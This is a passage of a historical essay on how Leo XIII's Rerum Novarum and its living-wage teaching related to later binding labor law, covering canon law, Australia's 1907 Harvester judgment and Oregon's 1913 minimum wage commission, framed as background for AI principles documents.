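# How Moral Teaching Documents Became Binding Labor Law, and What This Predicts for AI Principles

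## Moral documents, binding law and the terms used to compare them

*Rerum Novarum* is an encyclical on the condition of the working class that Pope Leo XIII sent to the bishops of the Catholic Church on May 15, 1891. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, authoritative for Catholics but without force in state law. Leo began by defending private property against the socialists and then turned to what employers, workers and governments owe one another. He wanted a minimum level for wages, limits on hours and freedom to form unions, and over the next half century many countries wrote all of these into law. It is hard to determine how much the letter contributed to those laws, but the answer bears on what to expect of the statements of principle about AI that governments, companies and churches have published in recent years.

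Leo argued that, whatever a worker and employer agree, pay must not be "insufficient to support a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner." He was answering a view he took to be common, that free consent settles the wage, so an employer who pays the agreed sum has met his whole duty and the state should intervene only if one side breaks the bargain. Leo accepted that work is personal, since a worker's strength belongs to him, and that if it were only personal, he could accept any wage or none. But work is also necessary, because the poor have no other way to stay alive, and staying alive is a duty that nobody may waive. A worker who accepts too little because no employer offers more is therefore, in Leo's words, a "victim of force and injustice."

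That is the core of the living wage, which is based on what a worker, usually with a family, needs for a decent life, whatever the market would pay. It is less clear whether Leo himself meant to include the family. His sentence about justice mentions only the wage-earner. The wife and children appear in the next paragraph, where he remarks that a man whose pay comfortably supports them all will find it easy to save. Later popes clearly included the family. According to a summary by the Jesuit Social Research Institute at Loyola University New Orleans (JSRI, 2019), John Paul II held that the pay of a head of family must be enough to maintain a family and give it some security.

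Leo didn't set a number of working hours either. He wrote that rest should match how much the work wore people down, that miners should work shorter days than others, and that children should stay out of factories until their bodies and minds had developed. He wanted employers to leave Sundays free for worship. He also thought women were naturally suited to work at home, a view modern labor law has mostly abandoned.

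He wrote that unions exist by natural right, so a state may dissolve a dangerous one but may not ban unions in general. He had in mind Catholic unions, some of which included both employers and workers. The state must step in when a class suffers harm that "can in no other way be met or prevented," but must go no further than the remedy requires. He preferred to leave wages, hours and factory sanitation to "societies or boards," with the state to be called on if needed.

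Workers could not enforce any of this in court. A miner whose pay was too low to feed him could quote the pope to his employer, priest or union, but could not sue for the shortfall.

### What authority these documents have

An encyclical carries authority inside the Church. Under canon 752 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* (1983), Catholics owe a "religious submission of the intellect and will" to papal teaching on faith or morals, even when the pope does not mean to settle the matter for good. Pius XII had insisted in 1950, in a passage that Simply Catholic quotes, that Catholics must assent to what encyclicals teach. But a contributor to the religious journal First Things pointed out that any encyclical contains statements at several levels of authority, so the assent owed varies from one statement to the next, and even a believer can't give a single answer to whether the whole document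 is binding.

Church law later took up the wage teaching itself. In *Canonizacion de la ley civil en materia de contratos*, an article on how church law adopts civil contract law, Tobon Mejia listed *Rerum Novarum* among the sources of canon 1524 in the Church's 1917 code. He read the canon as requiring everyone who hires labor, and clergy above all, to pay a decent and just wage, leave workers time for worship and family, and give them no work beyond their strength or unsuited to their age and sex. He also noted that it set no wage amount and no limit on hours.

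The current rule, canon 1286 in the Vatican's 1983 code, applies more narrowly. It requires administrators of church property to observe civil labor law and to pay "a just and decent wage," enough for employees and their dependents. Morrisey (2011), writing in *Canon Law* as a canon lawyer for Catholic hospitals, explained that the rule covers people who run works in the Church's name, not employers in general. He added that for the duty to observe civil labor law, church law adopts whatever civil law is in effect. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, which means making an outside document binding by naming it in a statute, treaty or contract. Here the Church incorporates state law, though one might expect the state to incorporate church teaching.

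By 1917, part of the encyclical had become a binding rule in one legal system, but it remained an opinion in the courts of most states. In this process, called hardening, content from a non-binding document becomes a rule whose breach has a legal consequence.

A professional code, such as a medical association's rules of ethics, is addressed to the members of one occupation. The association can reprimand or expel a member. These penalties may be serious, but an outsider usually gets a legal claim only if a statute or contract incorporates the code or a court applies it.

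International declarations come from governments, so they look more like law than they are. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a framework by political scientists and lawyers, observes that many UN General Assembly declarations state norms in legal language although the assembly has no formal power to legislate. The governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also issue guidelines for multinational companies, normally without intending to create legal duties. Yet over time such texts can change what states do and expect of each other, and some become customary law or treaties.

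A voluntary code is a set of conduct rules that companies choose to sign and may withdraw from. A company that breaks one often faces nothing worse than bad publicity, unless it has written the code into its contracts.

All of these are moral documents, which are published statements of what people or institutions ought to do that create no legal duty by themselves. AI principles documents are non-binding statements by a government, company, church or expert body on how to build or use AI. They come in all of these forms, and the papal example is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical of May 2026.

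### Stated, binding, enforced, followed

People can mean several things when they say that a principle "became law", and much of the confusion about moral documents comes from mixing up these meanings. For example, Leo stated the rule that pay must support the worker. The rule binds in law once an employer who breaks it incurs some legal consequence, such as a debt for the unpaid difference, even if nobody ever collects. Enforcement starts when an inspector, a union or the worker pursues the money. Finding out whether employers follow the rule requires checking what they actually pay.

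Any of these can occur without the next. For three decades after 1802, the British factory acts bound mill owners, but no effective inspectorate enforced them. An employer may also pay a living wage that no law requires, out of conscience, out of fear of a strike, or because workers are scarce and he would have to pay that much anyway. In the last case, his conduct matches the rule but was not caused by it.

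The Church's own record as an employer suggests a gap of this kind. In 1948 the Colombian bishops reminded parish priests, in a notice that Tobon Mejia reprinted, that workers on parish projects had a right to the benefits in the civil labor laws. The reminder suggests that some parishes were not providing them. In Church Life Journal's *A Just Wage for Church Employees*, a teacher of Catholic social doctrine admitted that the doctrine is "hard to swallow and often challenging to heed." Neither source measures what church employers pay.

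Leo also used the word "bind" in a different sense. He held that a human law binds only if it accords with right reason, and that natural justice binds without any statute. By that standard, the wage rule already bound every employer in 1891. A historian of legislation needs the narrower sense, in which a rule is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence.

Abbott and colleagues kept legal form and compliance separate because, if "more legal" already meant "better obeyed," nobody could investigate whether putting a norm into legal form makes people obey it. They also thought that people comply for many reasons besides law, including reputation and the hope of reciprocity.

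### Three measures of how hard a rule is

Their framework grades a rule by its degree of obligation, precision and delegation, each of which can be high while the others are low.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those under it. Unconditional duties in instruments whose makers meant to create law rank highest. Duties with escape clauses rank lower, followed by those that only urge action, such as the promise of states in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights "to take steps" toward the rights it lists. Norms from bodies with no power to make law rank below these. Texts whose drafters expressly denied any legal intent rank lowest, such as the 1992 statement on forests with "Non-Legally Binding" in its title.

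Precision is how exactly a rule specifies what someone must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" sets the limit in advance, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards what counted as reckless. A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign would slow them to 40, but a limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

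Delegation means giving a third party authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes under it and perhaps make further rules. It ranges from none, when the parties just bargain, to its highest level, when courts issue binding decisions and hear private complaints.

The measures interact, which matters a great deal for wages. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade," a phrase about as vague as "a decent wage." It works as hard law because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Without a court or agency, people subject to a vague norm mostly interpret it for themselves, probably in their own favor. A loose moral standard can therefore become justiciable, meaning that a court can apply it in a dispute, once a tribunal has the power to put a figure on it, as an Australian judge did in the Harvester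 judgment of 1907.

The authors designed this framework for relations between states and conceded that none of the three can be fully measured. Their model of hard law was the domestic statute, so the framework applies easily to a minimum wage act. It fits a papal letter less well, and the scores below are rough judgments. The middle column shows the same teaching after it had entered church law.

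| | Wage passage of *Rerum Novarum* (1891) | Canon 1286 (1983) | Ordinary minimum wage statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: commanding language from an author with no power to legislate for employers | High within the Church, for administrators of its property only | High: underpayment is a breach of law |
| Precision | Low: enough to support a frugal worker, with no sum | Low: a decent wage for employees and dependents, with no sum | High: a sum per hour for a defined group of workers |
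| Delegation | Very low: Leo recommends boards but gives none any authority | Moderate: bishops supervise administrators and may intervene | High: inspectors and courts |

The precision score is the most open to dispute. John A. Ryan, an American priest and economist, answered the charge of vagueness in the Catholic Encyclopedia's 1911 entry on *Rerum Novarum*. He wrote that the letter was as specific as a document for several countries at different stages of industrial development could be, and that on wages it was "strikingly definite." Morrisey made a similar defense a century later, arguing that the Church cannot set one norm for everywhere because needs vary by place and person.

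Ryan was right about the principle. Leo plainly denied that agreement alone makes a wage just, and some cases are easy under his test, such as pay that will not buy food. But a judge with an ordinary case would have to decide whether to count children, how much rent is frugal, and what to do about a worker who is not well-behaved. The English translations also differ. The Vatican's refers to supporting the worker, while the one Ryan quoted refers to his "reasonable and frugal comfort," which sounds like more money. Ryan evidently saw the problem, since he named a specific amount in his 1906 book, according to the American Catholic History Classroom's *A Living Wage* page.

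The letter scores low on delegation because Leo left it to others to create the institution he proposed. The proposal still deserves some credit, since boards that settle wages trade by trade, backed by the state, are a workable design for a labor law.

A rule can score high on all three measures without being generous. A legislature can pass a minimum wage that is fully hard law but set it below what anyone could live on. The statute would then be stronger law than the encyclical but require a lower wage. Abbott and colleagues treat a rule's content and its legal form as separate matters for this reason, and anyone who claims that a moral document "became law" should show how much of its content survived.

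### A field that already had law

Governments were already regulating labor when Leo wrote his encyclical in 1891. Britain had been passing factory acts since 1802, and Germany had introduced compulsory insurance for sickness in 1883, for accidents in 1884 and for old age and disability in 1889. Leo acknowledged in his opening paragraph that legislatures were busy with the labor question. Tobon Mejia names Cardinal Manning in England and Albert de Mun in France among the Catholic reformers who came before the encyclical. Forty years later, in *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI (1931) described both employers and workers going to Rome to beg for guidance in an argument already under way. A labor law passed after 1891 may therefore owe the encyclical a lot, a little or nothing, and we cannot tell which from the date alone.

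Where a document did matter, somebody had to do the converting. An intermediary is the person or organization, such as a drafter, union, party or court, that turns a document's content into a rule. The main routes are these:

- A court or tribunal that has to apply a vague statute can borrow a moral standard to give the words a meaning.
- Reformers can draft the bills themselves and then help administer them, as Ryan hoped to do when he published the program of social reform by legislation that Barga, in *Monsignor John Augustine Ryan (1869-1945)*, dates to 1909.
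- Political parties and unions can adopt the document as a program and write it into statutes or a constitution when they get the votes.
- Legislators, regulators and courts can make a professional code count in law, by naming it in a rule or by using it to decide what the law already expects.
- Governments can turn a declaration into a treaty, follow it until it counts as custom, or attach it to a trade or loan agreement, which is how the World Bank's policies on indigenous peoples come to bind borrowers.
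- A legislature can take a code that some companies joined by choice and impose it on all of them.

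## How to tell whether a document caused a law: Australia's living wage

In November 1907 Henry Bournes Higgins, an Australian judge, ruled that a fair wage for an unskilled laborer was 7 shillings a day, which he thought would keep a family in "frugal comfort." The ruling, known as the Harvester judgment, became the foundation of Australia's minimum wage. *Rerum Novarum* had used nearly the same words in English sixteen years earlier. Several prominent Australians, including a former prime minister, have concluded that the pope influenced Higgins, but others doubt it. Enough of the record survives to check the claim in some detail.

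Four kinds of evidence help with a dispute like this:

- Dates can rule a claim out, since a document can't have caused a rule that came before it. They do much less to establish one, because everything else that happened in between is also a possible cause.
- Shared wording suggests that the rule-maker had read the document, or had read someone who had. It counts for more if the phrase is unusual or if a whole argument matches. But a judge can borrow a phrase to dress up a decision he would have made anyway.
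- The rule-makers' own testimony is most useful when it is private and dates from the time. People forget their sources, flatter their allies and leave out names that would embarrass them, so silence is weaker evidence than a denial.
- Comparison with places the document did not reach is the only direct check on whether the rule would have come anyway. It requires places that were otherwise similar, and these are hard to find for a letter that newspapers reprinted around the world.

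### From an excise on harvesters to 7 shillings a day

According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a survey of colonial constitutions, Australia's federal Parliament wanted workers to share in what manufacturers gained from high import duties, a policy known as New Protection. In 1906 it put a duty of £12 on each imported stripper harvester, a machine for harvesting wheat, and an excise of £6 on each one made in Australia. A local manufacturer could avoid the excise if the president of the Commonwealth Court of Conciliation and Arbitration declared the wages he paid "fair and reasonable." Parliament did not define those words, so the task fell to Higgins, who became the court's president in 1907.

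Some 112 manufacturers in the state of Victoria applied for the exemption. Higgins chose to hear Hugh Victor McKay first because McKay's Sunshine works outside Melbourne was one of the largest, with nearly 500 employees, and because the unions planned to oppose his application strongly. In the judgment, *Ex parte H. V. McKay* (1907), Higgins complained that Parliament had handed a judge a political question. He reasoned that Parliament must have meant to give workers something they could not get by bargaining individually, since otherwise it would not have needed to legislate, so the market rate could not be the test. The only other standard he could think of was "the normal needs of the average employee," regarded as a human being in a civilized community.

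Higgins compared this to lending out horses. If the borrower promises to treat them fairly and reasonably, he plainly owes them food, water and shelter. A worker's fair and reasonable pay must likewise cover food, shelter, clothing and "a condition of frugal comfort estimated by current human standards." McKay's profits did not affect the decision. Higgins refused to order McKay to open his books, and McKay's lawyer conceded that his client could afford whatever wage the court found fair.

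Higgins then needed a figure. Museums Victoria's *The World's First Minimum Wage* traces his request for household budgets to an article by Vida Goldstein, a women's rights campaigner who had published a list of them. Three women gave evidence. One, Kate Russell, had kept house on the 36 shillings a week her husband earned at a candle factory, the same wage as most of McKay's laborers. She testified that she was always in debt, and Higgins noted that she could not give her husband meat on about three days a week.

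Higgins calculated from the lists of nine housewives that rent, food and fuel for about five people cost 32 shillings and 5 pence a week. On 36 shillings, that left 3 shillings and 7 pence for clothes, boots, furniture, fares, union dues, medicine, tobacco and everything else. McKay's lawyer had a fortnight to find contrary evidence and found none.

The budgets were weaker evidence than they sound. The Fair Work Commission's *Waltzing Matilda and the Sunshine Harvester Factory*, a history of the minimum wage, lists eleven households that gave figures. Most of the breadwinners were blacksmiths, molders or other tradesmen, two were union secretaries, and none was working as a laborer at the time. The family of five seems to have been a rough guess. In 1921 another judge of the same court put the average at 1.6 children.

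The budgets showed that 6 shillings was too little, but Higgins got the figure of 7 shillings from what other employers paid. Melbourne's city council, its Metropolitan Board and thirteen of the seventeen municipal councils he checked all had a minimum of 7 shillings, as did an agreement for the same industry in Adelaide. He wavered between 7 shillings and 7 shillings and sixpence, and chose the lower figure because he did not think he could call an employer unreasonable for paying it. He added more for skill, up to 10 shillings for a blacksmith and 11 for a pattern maker. A laborer on the new rate would earn 42 shillings for a full week and have about 9 shillings and 7 pence left after rent, food and fuel.

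### How the standard outlived its law

McKay refused to raise his workers' wages or pay the excise, and the government sued him and another manufacturer, Barger. On June 26, 1908, the High Court ruled three to two in *R v Barger* that the excise act was invalid. *The New Protection* (1908), the Dominion's report the next day, gives the main reason as the act not being, in substance, a use of the power to tax. The majority added that even a genuine tax act could not also regulate factory conditions, because section 55 of the constitution allowed a tax law to deal only with taxation. They also thought Parliament had legislated on matters that belonged to the states. Higgins was one of the two dissenting judges.

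The first binding form of the living wage lasted less than eight months. *The Harvester Judgment* (Macarthy, 1967), a doctoral thesis on the judgment's causes and effects, reproduces a union newspaper's cartoon from that July, with a news item reporting that employers in the industry had announced general pay cuts.

The standard survived because Higgins's court could also settle industrial disputes that crossed state borders. Its decisions, called awards, set pay for the employers and unions involved. Higgins had proposed this power at the constitutional convention of 1897–98, where it passed by 22 votes to 19. In 1908 he began putting the 7 shillings into awards. He explained to the poet Mary Gilmore in 1909 that a dispute would not stay settled unless the pay was fair and reasonable, and that he gave those words the same meaning as before. No legislature had enacted the standard. Higgins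 applied it under the statute on industrial disputes after the earlier statute had lost its force.

The Harvester standard spread slowly. The federal court made only twenty awards between 1905 and 1914, according to the Fair Work Commission's history, while state tribunals made most awards, often at 36 shillings a week. Employers' associations outside shipping mostly boycotted the federal court. Macarthy estimates that the average unskilled man earned about four-fifths of the Harvester wage until 1921. During the 1920s, state tribunals adopted the standard and it came to cover most Australian employees.

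By then its content had changed. In 1912 Higgins's court set the minimum for jobs done mainly by women at 54 percent of the men's rate, on the theory that women had only themselves to support. From 1913 the court treated the 7 shillings, which had begun as an estimate of need, as a fixed amount to be raised with inflation. When a royal commission recalculated a family's needs in 1919 and reached a higher sum, the court rejected it as unsustainable.

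### Did "frugal comfort" come from the pope?

The encyclical appeared early enough that it could have influenced Higgins. It was published in May 1891, and the earliest sign of his support for a minimum wage in Macarthy's account is a newspaper report of September 1894. But the idea was already circulating before the encyclical. According to the commission's history, the Queensland politician Samuel Griffith argued in 1890 that workers should get a wage adequate for a reasonable standard of life. Griffith later became chief justice and voted to strike down the excise act, so he evidently thought a law could be invalid even if its principle was good.

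The same history includes an even earlier statement, dated 1888, in which the president of the New South Wales arbitration court held that every worker should earn enough to marry and bring up a family. The date and the speaker can't both be right, because New South Wales did not create its arbitration court until 1901, and a president of that court would have been speaking at least ten years after the encyclical. Only Griffith's statement is reliable, and it is vaguer and does not mention a family.

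Macarthy argues that the main causes of the 1907 judgment were economic and political. Many laborers had earned 7 shillings a day in the boom of the 1880s, before depression cut wages to 5 or 6, and he reads the award as an attempt to restore the old level. He also describes a bargain in which manufacturers wanted tariffs, unions wanted wage tribunals, and neither had the votes alone. In Victoria, Parliament approved few new wage boards between 1902 and 1905, when manufacturers already had a federal tariff. It approved more over the next two years, when they needed labor's support for a higher one. This timing fits a political bargain better than a moral conversion.

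This explains the excise act and the sum of 7 shillings well. It explains less well why Higgins took "fair and reasonable" to mean the needs of a family, and this is where the encyclical is most likely to have had an influence. Macarthy argues that the living wage had become widely accepted, since even employers who said they couldn't afford one rarely denied a moral duty to pay it. But that doesn't explain where the norm came from, and churches may well have contributed to it.

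The match in wording depends on the translation. Higgins's phrase "frugal comfort" appears in the older English version as "reasonable and frugal comfort." That version was also printed as a pamphlet called *The Condition of Labor*. In the Vatican's current text, "frugal" describes the worker instead.

The older version was the one that circulated in Australia and New Zealand. In June 1891 the New Zealand Tablet's *The Encyclical* reported that Cardinal Manning and Archbishop Walsh were working on an English translation. That August, Cardinal Moran gave a lecture, *The Rights and Duties of Labour*, to a packed hall in Sydney and quoted a passage that matches the pamphlet word for word. Members of the new parliamentary Labor party were on the platform, and the former president of a royal commission on strikes chaired the lecture. Moran said wages should provide for "the rainy day" and for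 the "frugal support" of a wife and family. Higgins later listed "frugal comfort, provision for evil days" among the things a reasonable wage must cover, wording that is at least as close to Moran's as to Leo's.

So he could have read the words, but nothing shows that he did, and neither "frugal" nor "comfort" was a rare word. It would help to know how often colonial newspapers used the phrase "frugal comfort" before May 1891. If they used it every week, the match is very weak evidence that he took it from the document.

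Leo and Higgins made similar arguments, but a lawyer could have reached the same conclusion without reading Leo. Leo held that a worker who accepts bad terms out of necessity is a victim of force. Higgins wrote that a man who takes a low wage "to avoid starvation or pauperism" for himself and his family has not made a fair agreement. Higgins supported the point with an English case on lawyers' fees, in which the judges had distinguished whether a bargain was fairly obtained from whether its amount was reasonable. English law had other versions of this idea. Moran himself quoted Lord Coleridge, the chief justice of England, on nominally free contracts that could be "cruel instruments of tyranny."

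Higgins never credited a moral teaching document, as far as we can tell from his published judgment and the letters and articles quoted since. The judgment referred to a US labor bulletin, the Victorian Railways, other awards and the wages that councils paid. A Jesuit speaker collected his later writing in a lecture that the Australian Catholic University (2017) published for the judgment's 110th anniversary. In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1915, Higgins based the family wage on Walt Whitman's "divine average." In 1916 he told the American law professor Felix Frankfurter that his court had found its principles, or "invented" them, in "the storehouse of justice and humanity." The churchman he quoted on poverty in a 1917 speech was Richard Hooker, an Anglican. In the preface to his 1922 book, he claimed to have had "no teacher other than experience."

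That is close to a denial, though judges like to present themselves as self-taught. Higgins also had a reason not to mention the encyclical. He was the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman, in a country where Protestants and Catholics distrusted each other. An Anglican bishop who wanted to help Higgins's ally Alfred Deakin win votes warned that sectarian feeling would make open support harmful. Higgins already expected political attack and would have gained nothing by citing a pope. But he supported Irish home rule and was on warm terms with Melbourne's Catholic archbishop, so he could easily have heard the encyclical discussed.

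Most people who say the encyclical influenced Higgins have been more confident than their evidence justifies. Bob Hawke, the former prime minister, said in 2010 that it "deeply influenced" Higgins's thinking when he argued for the arbitration power in the 1890s. Michael Kirby, a former High Court judge, said in 2004 that Higgins had "embraced" Leo's ideas in that decade, which Kirby thought remarkable for someone of Higgins's background. Both claims concern the constitutional power more than the wage formula, and the lecture quotes no letter or diary to support either. Eureka Street, a Jesuit magazine, made a similar claim in 2011.

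Catholic employment advocates cited Hawke and Kirby in 2017 when they asked the Fair Work Commission for a higher minimum wage, according to The Record's *Harvester minimum wage case commemorated and invoked on its 110th anniversary* (2017). The papal connection may be true, but it was useful to the advocates, which is a reason to look for other evidence. The Catholic Weekly's *The papal encyclical that helped set Australia's national wage* makes the more cautious claim that the encyclical had its influence through Catholics active in politics and the unions. This is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on what one judge had read.

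The Jesuit lecturer had a motive to agree but did not. He thought Leo's sentiments would have appealed to Higgins "had he read them," but he saw only a correlation and wanted more evidence before calling it a cause. He seems to be right. Higgins may well have picked up the phrase from the pamphlet or from someone like Moran. But the excise act came from tariff politics and the 7 shillings from council pay scales, and both would have been the same if Higgins had written "modest comfort" instead.

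### Places with less of the encyclical, and places with more

New Zealand and Victoria both regulated wages before the Harvester judgment. New Zealand's Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Act of 1894 let a registered union bring an employer before a conciliation board and then an arbitration court, whose awards bound both sides. The Act contained no living wage standard. When Higgins set 10 shillings for carpenters, he noted that this was the usual rate in the New Zealand awards he had seen.

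Victoria's factory act of 1896 created wage boards for a few trades with notoriously low pay, such as clothing, furniture and baking. Each board had a chairman and equal numbers of employers and workers, and it set minimum pay rates for its trade. The Anti-Sweating League had exposed conditions in these trades, and its campaign moved Higgins, then a Victorian politician, among others. In July 1896 he attacked the colony's upper house for wrecking the bill.

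These boards resembled the ones Leo had recommended, but their wage rule was nearly the opposite of his. By 1907 many Victorian boards could not set a minimum above the average that "reputable employers" already paid, and on appeal a judge had to lower any rate that might harm the trade. Higgins refused to rely on boards capped at that average, because a minimum based on what employers chose to pay could not be used to judge whether they paid enough. He later applied something like Leo's standard, but without the boards. If legislators and judges had been working from the encyclical, one might expect them to have adopted the boards and the standard together.

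Neither place is a proper control, because the encyclical had reached both. The New Zealand Tablet's *The Modern Revolutionary Spirit* printed the opening in English in July 1891. By September, *The Papal Encyclical*, a letter by Bendely in the Lyttelton Times, a general daily, had quoted the older translation with approval. These laws therefore can't prove that wage regulation would have come without Leo, but they do show that Protestant-majority colonies with strong labor movements could produce it without adopting his wage standard. Moran had told his Sydney audience that Australians already generally recognized the rights he was describing, including a wage that would support a family. He had no reason to play down the pope's originality, so his remark is decent evidence that Australian agreement with the encyclical mostly predated it.

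Countries with more Catholics and more clergy to preach the encyclical offer a rougher comparison. If the encyclical were a strong cause of wage laws, Italy, Spain, Belgium and France should have passed them early. None of them had a minimum wage law by 1907. France passed its first in 1915, and only for women who did clothing work at home. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a modest one, because these countries differed from Australia in many other ways, including weaker unions and, in France and Italy, governments at odds with the Church.

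Political scientists have compared Catholic and Protestant countries more systematically, though for a later period. Francis Castles's 1994 article *On Religion and Public Policy* found that Catholicism was associated with differences in social spending, family patterns and women's employment across the rich democracies of the OECD. Kees van Kersbergen's 1995 book *Social Capitalism* studied Germany, Italy and the Netherlands after 1945 and concluded that Christian democratic parties had built a distinct kind of welfare state, with generous cash benefits tied to a breadwinner's earnings and little emphasis on making incomes equal.

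In *Development and Crisis of the Welfare State* (2001), Evelyne Huber and John Stephens combined statistics on the advanced democracies with nine national histories, including Australia's and New Zealand's. They found that long periods of either Christian democratic or social democratic government raised social spending. The Christian democrats relied on cash transfers, while the social democrats did more to build public services and redistribute income.

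These results are good evidence that organized Catholicism affected social policy, but weak evidence about the effect of any particular text, because the researchers measured Catholic populations and years of party government, not exposure to an encyclical. They also don't fit the Australian case well. No Christian democratic party ever governed Australia, and in the 1980s Castles, who saw religion as an important cause elsewhere, had explained the wage systems of Australia and New Zealand by the strength of their labor movements and the bargain over tariffs.

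## Reformers who drafted and administered minimum wage laws in the United States

Nobody has shown that Higgins read *Rerum Novarum*. The connection is much easier to establish in Oregon, where Edwin O'Hara, a Catholic priest, chaired the committee that drafted the state's 1913 minimum wage law and then chaired the commission that set the wages. O'Hara had studied at the seminary in St. Paul, Minnesota, under John A. Ryan, who based his case for a legal minimum wage on Leo's encyclical. A moral document becomes a binding rule most directly when people who believe the doctrine write the bill and then run the agency. But we can't tell from who wrote a law whether it would have passed without them.

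### From a natural right to a sum of money

Ryan published his doctoral thesis, *A Living Wage*, in 1906. According to *Strange Bedfellows*, Hammond's study of Ryan and the economists of his time, Ryan argued that every person has a duty to know and love God and neighbor. Nobody can do this without a reasonable standard of living, he reasoned, so everyone has a right to one, and other people must not stand in the way.

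Ryan put the duty to pay a living wage first on the employer, who distributes the income from what the workers produce and benefits most directly from their labor. He added that an employer can usually wait for a better bargain, while a worker without savings needs wages to eat. Ryan thought the state should compel an employer who could pay a living wage but refused. In his view, an employer who could not pay owed nothing, and the duty passed to others who were better off, but an employer who spent money on luxuries for himself could not claim he was unable to pay.

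Leo had not named a figure. Ryan used other researchers' estimates of what a family needed, which ranged from about $600 to $800 a year, and treated $600 as the minimum for a living wage. He wanted single men to receive the family wage too, because employers would otherwise prefer to hire them. He also thought that women who supported themselves should earn a living wage, and that women who did the same work as men should get the same pay. Employers could still object that Ryan's figure was too high, but they could no longer dismiss the idea as too vague to discuss.

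Few social scientists were persuaded by Ryan's theology. The sociologist T. J. Riley said in a review that the chapters on natural rights would convince only readers who already agreed with them. But Richard Ely, a leading reform economist, found Ryan a publisher and wrote the book's introduction, according to the American Catholic History Classroom's *Who Was John A. Ryan*. Ryan was soon working with reformers who agreed with his conclusion but ignored the premises behind it.

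The same biography credits Ryan with model minimum wage bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin. Hammond confirms that he helped draft Minnesota's law. The Wisconsin claim is less certain, because *Minimum-Wage Laws*, an article written before the 1913 legislative sessions, names the economist John R. Commons as that bill's drafter. Both men may have worked on it. Oregon's reformers borrowed from the Wisconsin bill, so one of the apparent links between Ryan and Oregon may actually be a link to Commons.

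### Gleason's survey

In 1912 Florence Kelley asked the Oregon branch of the National Consumers' League to study wages. Kelley led the league, which campaigned for better conditions for working women. The Oregon History Project's *Social Welfare Survey* explains that the league thought Oregon was an ideal place to begin. The branch had helped defend the state's ten-hour limit on women's workdays, which the US Supreme Court upheld in *Muller v. Oregon* in 1908.

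The branch made O'Hara chair of the study committee and hired Caroline Gleason to run the survey. Gleason was a Catholic from Minneapolis who had taught in Portland and then studied social work in Chicago, where she became interested in women's working conditions, according to Bunting's *Caroline Gleason (1886-1962)*.

Her staff tried to record women's wages in every line of work, what it cost them to stay healthy and respectable, and their workplace conditions. They questioned women and employers, inspected workplaces and followed women through whole days of work. The results filled 37 tables. The investigators concluded that a woman needed $10 a week to live decently and that most self-supporting women earned considerably less. They also found that many women supported themselves or brought in money their families depended on, although employers' defenders often said that women worked for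 "pin money."

The league wanted the survey to help win a law, and the committee had settled on the law before it had the results. The Morning Oregonian (1912) reported on October 4 that the committee was circulating a draft bill with provisional minimums of $9 a week in Portland's county and $7.80 elsewhere. O'Hara expected the final report, due in January, to change these only slightly.

That is a reason to look for critics, though it doesn't make the $10 figure wrong. Frank Taussig, an economist who doubted the value of minimum wages, argued in 1916 that women's pay often looked inadequate only because investigators overlooked how cheaply a daughter could live with her parents. Gleason's evidence on family income partly rebuts this, because a daughter's cheap lodging at home doesn't justify paying her less if her family needs her wages.

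### The 1913 statute

Under the October draft, the state's labor commissioner would calculate every two years what food, housing and clothing cost a self-supporting woman in each county, and no employer could pay less. An underpaid woman could sue for the difference, with damages, "notwithstanding any agreement to work for such lesser wage."

The clause barring workers from signing away the minimum wage expressed Leo's central claim, that consent does not make a low wage just, as a rule a court could apply. But a lawyer who had never heard of Leo would probably have included it too, since a minimum wage that workers can sign away is useless.

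The final statute replaced the draft's formula with a general standard: employers could not pay women less than they needed to live and stay healthy. It left a new Industrial Welfare Commission to decide how much that was in each occupation. The three unpaid commissioners represented employers, employees and the public. According to Dilg, in *Oregon Industrial Welfare Commission*, they could inspect payrolls, compel testimony and limit working hours, and violators faced fines of $25 to $100 and up to three months in jail.

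Dilg, who has written at length on the law's history, reports that the bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House with three votes against. The Bend Bulletin's *House Has Task Before It* (1913) confirms that the Senate had passed the bill by early February but gives no count. A decade later, the state's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that the bill had passed without a dissenting vote. Dilg's account is more credible because it is more specific and fits the Oregon History Project's description of the vote as "near-unanimous," and because the lawyers had an obvious reason to overstate the bill's support.

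### Wages set by a priest's commission

Governor Oswald West appointed O'Hara to head the commission, according to Bunting's *Fr. Edwin O'Hara (1881-1956)*, and Gleason became its paid secretary. They first asked employers to suggest acceptable wage figures. When that failed, they called a conference for each industry, with equal numbers of employers, workers and members of the public, and held public hearings on each conference's recommendations.

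By the end of 1913 the commission was issuing compulsory orders. The Oregon History Project's *Industrial Welfare Commission Order No. 22* gives the minimum wages as $8.25 a week in smaller towns and up to $9.25 for some jobs in Portland. The commission commonly limited work to nine hours a day and 54 a week. It also banned night work and required a 45-minute lunch break. Later it added a sanitary code, which included a ban on spitting on the floor.

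None of the wage orders reached $10, even after the commission revised them in 1916. The priest believed in a living wage and the statute required one, but he ordered less than his own committee had said a woman needed. The procedure probably explains much of this shortfall, since employers held a third of the seats at each conference and the commission almost always adopted what the conference proposed. In 1919 the commission raised the weekly minimum for experienced hotel and restaurant workers to $13.20, but prices had risen by about three quarters since 1913, so this bought less than $9.25 had in 1913.

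The orders changed what employers paid. Two federal investigators, Obenauer and Nienburg (1915), studied retail stores in *Effect of Minimum-Wage Determinations in Oregon*. The share of girls under 18 earning less than $6 a week fell from 26 percent before the orders to less than 1 percent afterwards. Men did not take over the women's jobs. Labor costs rose by about a third of a cent per dollar of sales, partly because trade was slack that year. The slack trade also makes the effect on employment hard to isolate. Some experienced women still received less than the legal rate. *Effects of the Minimum Wage in Oregon*, an article on the federal findings, mentions employers who moved or dismissed women at the end of their first year, when they would have qualified for full pay.

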